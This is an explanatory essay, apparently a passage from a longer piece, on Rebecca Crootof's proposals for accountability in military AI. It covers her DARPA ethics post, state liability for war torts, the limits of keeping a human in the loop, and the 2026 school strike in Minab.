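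DARPA still researches subjects Crootof cared about. In the same talk, Winchell mentioned mathematical methods for verifying how AI models behave and a new program that deals partly with the security of advanced AI systems. Crootof would probably call these ELSI programs. But she had tried to spread the habit of asking who else a program's results might affect, and a program on AI security can go ahead without anyone asking that.

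The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, has also pushed for speed. In testimony recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), he said his job was to deliver technology "at velocity and scale" and that he had consolidated DARPA and several other bodies under his leadership to reduce duplication. It is unclear how much this changed DARPA's work, because his office already oversaw the agency when Winchell arrived. If Crootof was right that ELSI reviews don't slow programs down, the reviews should be able to continue under leaders who want speed. But managers would have to believe her, and she had little evidence to offer them beyond the story of the abandoned comparison.

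DARPA's website still mentioned the post in July 2026. In *Structured for innovation*, the agency credited an unnamed "ELSI Visiting Scholar" with helping managers and performers engage the public and potential users while programs were in development. The wording may be left over from 2024. It goes further than Crootof's own account, since the public could not yet know about most of the programs she discussed with managers.

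## Designers' moral responsibility and states' legal liability

Before she went to DARPA, Crootof mostly wrote about what should happen after a weapon has hurt the wrong people. In her April 2024 essay, she described the new job as a move from "back-end" legal accountability, meaning responsibility and compensation after harm, to "front-end" moral accountability, meaning designers' responsibility to foresee and reduce harm while making the technology. She thinks military AI needs both, and her earlier work explains why she doesn't expect careful design to be enough.

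### Why the victims go unpaid

In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof imagined an autonomous weapon that patrols a stretch of sea, torpedoes anything it identifies as an enemy warship, and one day sinks a cruise ship. She thinks accidents like this are bound to happen because the software is too complex for anyone to predict fully, war is chaotic, and an enemy will try to confuse the weapon.

A court could convict a programmer of a war crime for setting the weapon to attack civilians, or a commander for sending it into a city knowing that it couldn't tell civilians from soldiers. But war crimes generally require someone to act willfully, meaning on purpose or recklessly (knowing the risk and accepting it). If nobody did, nobody has committed a war crime, and prosecuting the robot itself would make little sense.

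Courts can also convict commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Crootof argues that this doctrine doesn't work here either, because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a weapon can't commit one. It also requires that the commander had control and some warning, and a commander may have neither when a weapon reacts faster than a person can.

That leaves the state, which must make reparation when it breaks international law. But international humanitarian law allows a strike on a military target even if it kills civilians, as long as the deaths are not excessive compared with the military gain, and it excuses reasonable mistakes. A state that broke no rule owes the victims nothing, as Crootof explained in *The Case for War Torts* (2022).

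Victims of unlawful attacks often get nothing either. One government pays another, which doesn't have to pass the money on, and governments regularly sign away their citizens' claims in peace treaties. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, contrasts this with human rights and investment law, where the injured party brings the claim and receives the money. Criminal courts offer little help. By late 2022 the International Criminal Court had ordered reparations in three cases, and only one order required individual payments that matched people's losses. The defendant in that case couldn't pay, so a trust fund that relies largely on donations had to pay instead.

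Much of this applies equally to a family whose house a human pilot bombs by mistake. Autonomous weapons make the problem easier to see because they can remove the person everyone would otherwise blame. They may not make it worse, since Crootof accepted in 2016 that such weapons might be more accurate and humane than soldiers.

### War torts

In 2016 Crootof proposed that states be required to pay for war torts, which she defined as serious violations of international humanitarian law. She chose states because they decide which weapons to build and how to use them, and they have the money to pay.

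Crootof wanted states to be strictly liable for autonomous weapons, so that victims wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Carelessness would be nearly impossible to prove with software that even its designers can't fully explain. Strict liability would also give states a reason to use the weapons less, because they would pay for each wrongful killing. If states were liable only for carelessness, one that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing, however often it used the weapons.

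The 2016 version covered only violations, though, and a state could argue that a reasonable mistake wasn't one. In a second article, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) proposed closing this gap by making states pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts, whether or not autonomous weapons were involved. That brought her close to Michael Reisman, who in the 1990s had proposed a general duty to compensate civilians for unintended injuries.

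She has been less definite about how victims would claim. In 2016 she suggested a treaty and perhaps a special court, where independent officials could sue on behalf of people who lacked money or whose governments wouldn't act. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) compares tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds, mixed systems and domestic courts. One possible model is the fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, where claimants could choose between a fairly quick and certain payment and a lawsuit that might help them learn more about what happened. She wanted a permanent institution whatever the design, because the claims commission then under discussion for Ukraine would help Ukrainians but not victims of wars that attract less sympathy.

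Crootof's best example of why states might agree to this is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The United States offered the families money soon afterward and settled for $61.8 million in 1996, but it never admitted fault. She infers that governments may object more to accepting blame than to paying. That is plausible, but paying once to settle a case is very different from promising to pay for every future accident. States have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border pollution, and few have come into force.

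In 2016 Crootof answered that pollution is a different case. She argued that after a massacre by an autonomous weapon, the public would demand that someone be held accountable, and without a tort system, courts would probably stretch criminal law to find a culprit. States should therefore prefer to pay compensation. Her argument depends on states worrying about a disaster that hasn't happened yet, which they tend to do poorly.

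Ronen raises a different problem in *Avoid or compensate?*, arguing that a rule close to strict liability would probably upset the balance of interests in the law of war. One can imagine that a rich state might find it cheaper to pay than to take care, or that a force hiding among civilians could increase the compensation its enemy owed. Crootof's 2016 proposal allowed a defense where victims had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk, but that defense wouldn't help a state whose enemy had put the victims in danger.

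Others are still looking for a workable scheme. A more recent article, *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, proposes one modeled on an American compensation program from the Second World War.

### What DARPA's staff owe

None of these proposals would hold individual designers liable. In her 2024 essay, Crootof wrote that nobody at DARPA faces, or should face, legal liability for design choices. She gave two standard legal reasons: the staff lack the required state of mind, and they are too far from the harm to count as its legal cause.

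Suppose a program manager funds software that recognizes vehicles from the air, and years later it mistakes a bus for a tank. The manager never wanted that to happen, and it could happen only after a company built the system, the military bought it, a commander deployed it and an operator trusted it. Crootof's conclusion seems right for such a case. It is less obviously right for a manager who knew about a dangerous defect and hid it, a case she doesn't discuss.

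The manager still chose the program's goals and tests, and could have asked for a test with buses. So Crootof wants everyone involved in research to "feel morally accountable for their choices", even when they face no legal risk. But feeling accountable is weaker than being accountable to somebody. Nobody outside DARPA can demand an explanation from the manager, and the victims will probably never learn the manager's name.

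Work at the design stage can prevent deaths, which no payment can undo. It can also address harm that would never reach a war-torts court, such as damage to sea life or a rival's decision to build a similar weapon. But it works only for problems that somebody foresees, and even the builders of ARPANET did not foresee social media. Victims can claim compensation even for an accident that nobody foresaw.

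It is harder to say whether moral responsibility changes behavior without a penalty. People care about their work and what colleagues think of them, but URSA doesn't settle the question because its engineers mostly liked the advice anyway.

War torts could supply some of the missing pressure. If the Pentagon had to pay for accidents, it would have a financial reason to ask DARPA for safer designs. A program manager would feel little of that pressure, however, and would probably have left years before the first claim. DARPA could help by keeping the records of its ELSI assessments, so that investigators could later check whether a team had foreseen the problem. But people might speak less freely if they expected an investigator to read what they said.

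### Should carelessness be a war crime?

Some lawyers would rather extend criminal law. In a 2025 reply to fellow international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, Marta Bo argued for rethinking criminal responsibility so that it covers mistakes made with AI. An earlier proposal by Geoffrey Corn, which Crootof discusses in her 2016 article, would hold the officials who procure a weapon responsible for foreseeable failures in its review. That would bring criminal law much closer to DARPA, although its managers start research and usually leave procurement to others.

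Prosecuting individuals serves purposes that compensation from a foreign state does not serve very well. Human Rights Watch (2015) points out that punishment can deter others and gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned. It can also keep people from blaming a whole nation.

Crootof objects that war is full of fatal accidents, so if carelessness were a war crime, every commander would be a war criminal. Prosecutors, she argues, would either pick their cases for political reasons or bring none. She also doesn't think the rule could stay limited to AI, because it would be hard to explain why a careless drone strike is a crime when an equally careless artillery strike isn't. She considers it unjust to punish someone for a machine's unpredictable actions. In 2024 she added that even a broader criminal law would miss many unintended deaths.

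Crootof's argument works best against punishing ordinary negligence, where someone fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. It is weaker against a rule limited to gross negligence, where someone knows about the risk but wrongly trusts the precautions. She writes that courts already apply something like that standard to commanders whose subordinates commit crimes, and that the Netherlands and Azerbaijan recognize war crimes committed through negligence. Such a rule wouldn't make every commander a criminal, but it wouldn't compensate victims either. States could have both this rule and liability for war torts, since Crootof says that one act can be a war crime and a war tort.

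### Why a human in the loop isn't enough

A broader criminal law could also punish the wrong person. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) write that the ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realizing it. A notice showed which station was steering, but the helmsmen missed it because the print was so small.

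The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the system on its destroyers. Crootof and colleagues found no sign that anyone who had developed or deployed the system faced consequences. They use the researcher M.C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in the captain's position, who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact, and so protects the technology and its makers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns against scapegoating human supervisors for failures they often can't control.

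A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in a particular decision made with an algorithm. Officials like the idea because people cope better with unusual situations and machines are fast and consistent, so combining them should provide the advantages of both. Crootof and colleagues call this reasoning the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In practice, the combination can be slow, inflexible and biased.

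One cause is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. The *Vincennes* had humans in the loop, but after the ship's combat system labeled the airliner as a fighter jet, the crew authorized the shot despite data suggesting that the plane was no threat. People also lose skills they no longer practice. And it seems odd to ask a person to catch the mistakes of a machine that the military bought because it outperforms people.

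Human review can reduce a system's errors but still leave many. When Michigan used software to detect unemployment fraud, an audit found that 93% of the accusations the software made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed.

Crootof and colleagues want regulators to decide what the human is there to do, such as correct errors, explain decisions or slow things down, and then regulate the whole system with that job in mind. Among other examples, they cite US railroad rules that require designers of certain train-control systems to give operators enough warning to act and tell them what the automation is doing and why. Designers must also write down their assumptions about how people will behave, so that others can compare those assumptions with experience.

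This is a strong argument for starting early, as Crootof tried to do at DARPA. By the time a commander assigns someone to supervise a weapon, its designers have largely settled what that person will see and how long they will have to react. But the railroad rules are law, so companies have to follow them, while a program manager could decline Crootof's advice. *Humans in the Loop* therefore supports binding design rules better than voluntary ones.

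### The strike on the school in Minab

Early in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, dates the strike to March and says it killed at least 175 people, mainly schoolgirls. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that about 120 children died. The figures may be compatible, since Crootof's covers everyone killed, not just children.

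Crootof was writing in April, during the investigation. She thought the United States had probably carried out the strike and that bad data had probably caused it. Newsweek has since reported that press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

People were already speculating that Anthropic's AI model Claude had played a part. Crootof argued that blaming the technology would be a mistake whatever part it played, because the fault lay in how the Pentagon chose its targets. American forces had made similar errors before, killing at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in a strike there in 2021. Both times, she wrote, the operators read ambiguous information as proof of a legitimate target.

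Overreliance on AI would fit her argument, since the fault lies in how people use a machine. But AI also changes how much time people have to think. According to Newsweek, Maven, a targeting system from Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, though many people may have been checking targets at once. Crootof's title separates the Pentagon from AI more neatly than her article does, because she also warns that AI can multiply human errors.

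Her main complaint was that the Pentagon had known how to do better. In 2022 it published a plan to reduce civilian harm, then adopted a formal policy, created new internal institutions and hired about 166 people. Reducing civilian harm also had military value. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents traced half of the civilian harm cases in Afghanistan to misidentification and found that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians. She wrote that under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon scrapped the policies, eliminated the jobs and closed the institutions.

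Crootof wrote that the schoolgirls "paid the price" for this. She can't show that the 166 people would have prevented the strike, and nobody outside the Pentagon has the evidence to settle the question. But if the intelligence was outdated, somebody needed to check what the building was being used for, and the Pentagon had just cut people whose job was to prevent such mistakes.

Crootof didn't think private companies could fill the gap. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which Crootof called punishment. The courts have since disagreed, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional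 retaliation. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November. Few contractors are likely to risk such a designation, especially since, as Crootof notes, they don't have to pay for harm from defects in their products.

The civilian-harm programs had far more staff than the visiting scholar's post and better evidence that they served the military's own goals, yet new leaders closed them within a few years. An ELSI post would be even easier to lose, since DARPA could stop advertising it. Congress could make such programs harder to close by requiring them by law. It couldn't make reluctant leaders consider their advice.

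Crootof proposes legal structures that reward care "regardless of who is in charge". A war-torts system would need goodwill mainly at the start, when states would have to agree to join, whereas an adviser without a veto needs it in every meeting. For now, the families in Minab have no such system. If the strike was American and a reasonable mistake, the United States owes them nothing under international law. If it was American and unlawful, the United States would owe reparations to Iran, which wouldn't have to pass them on to the families.
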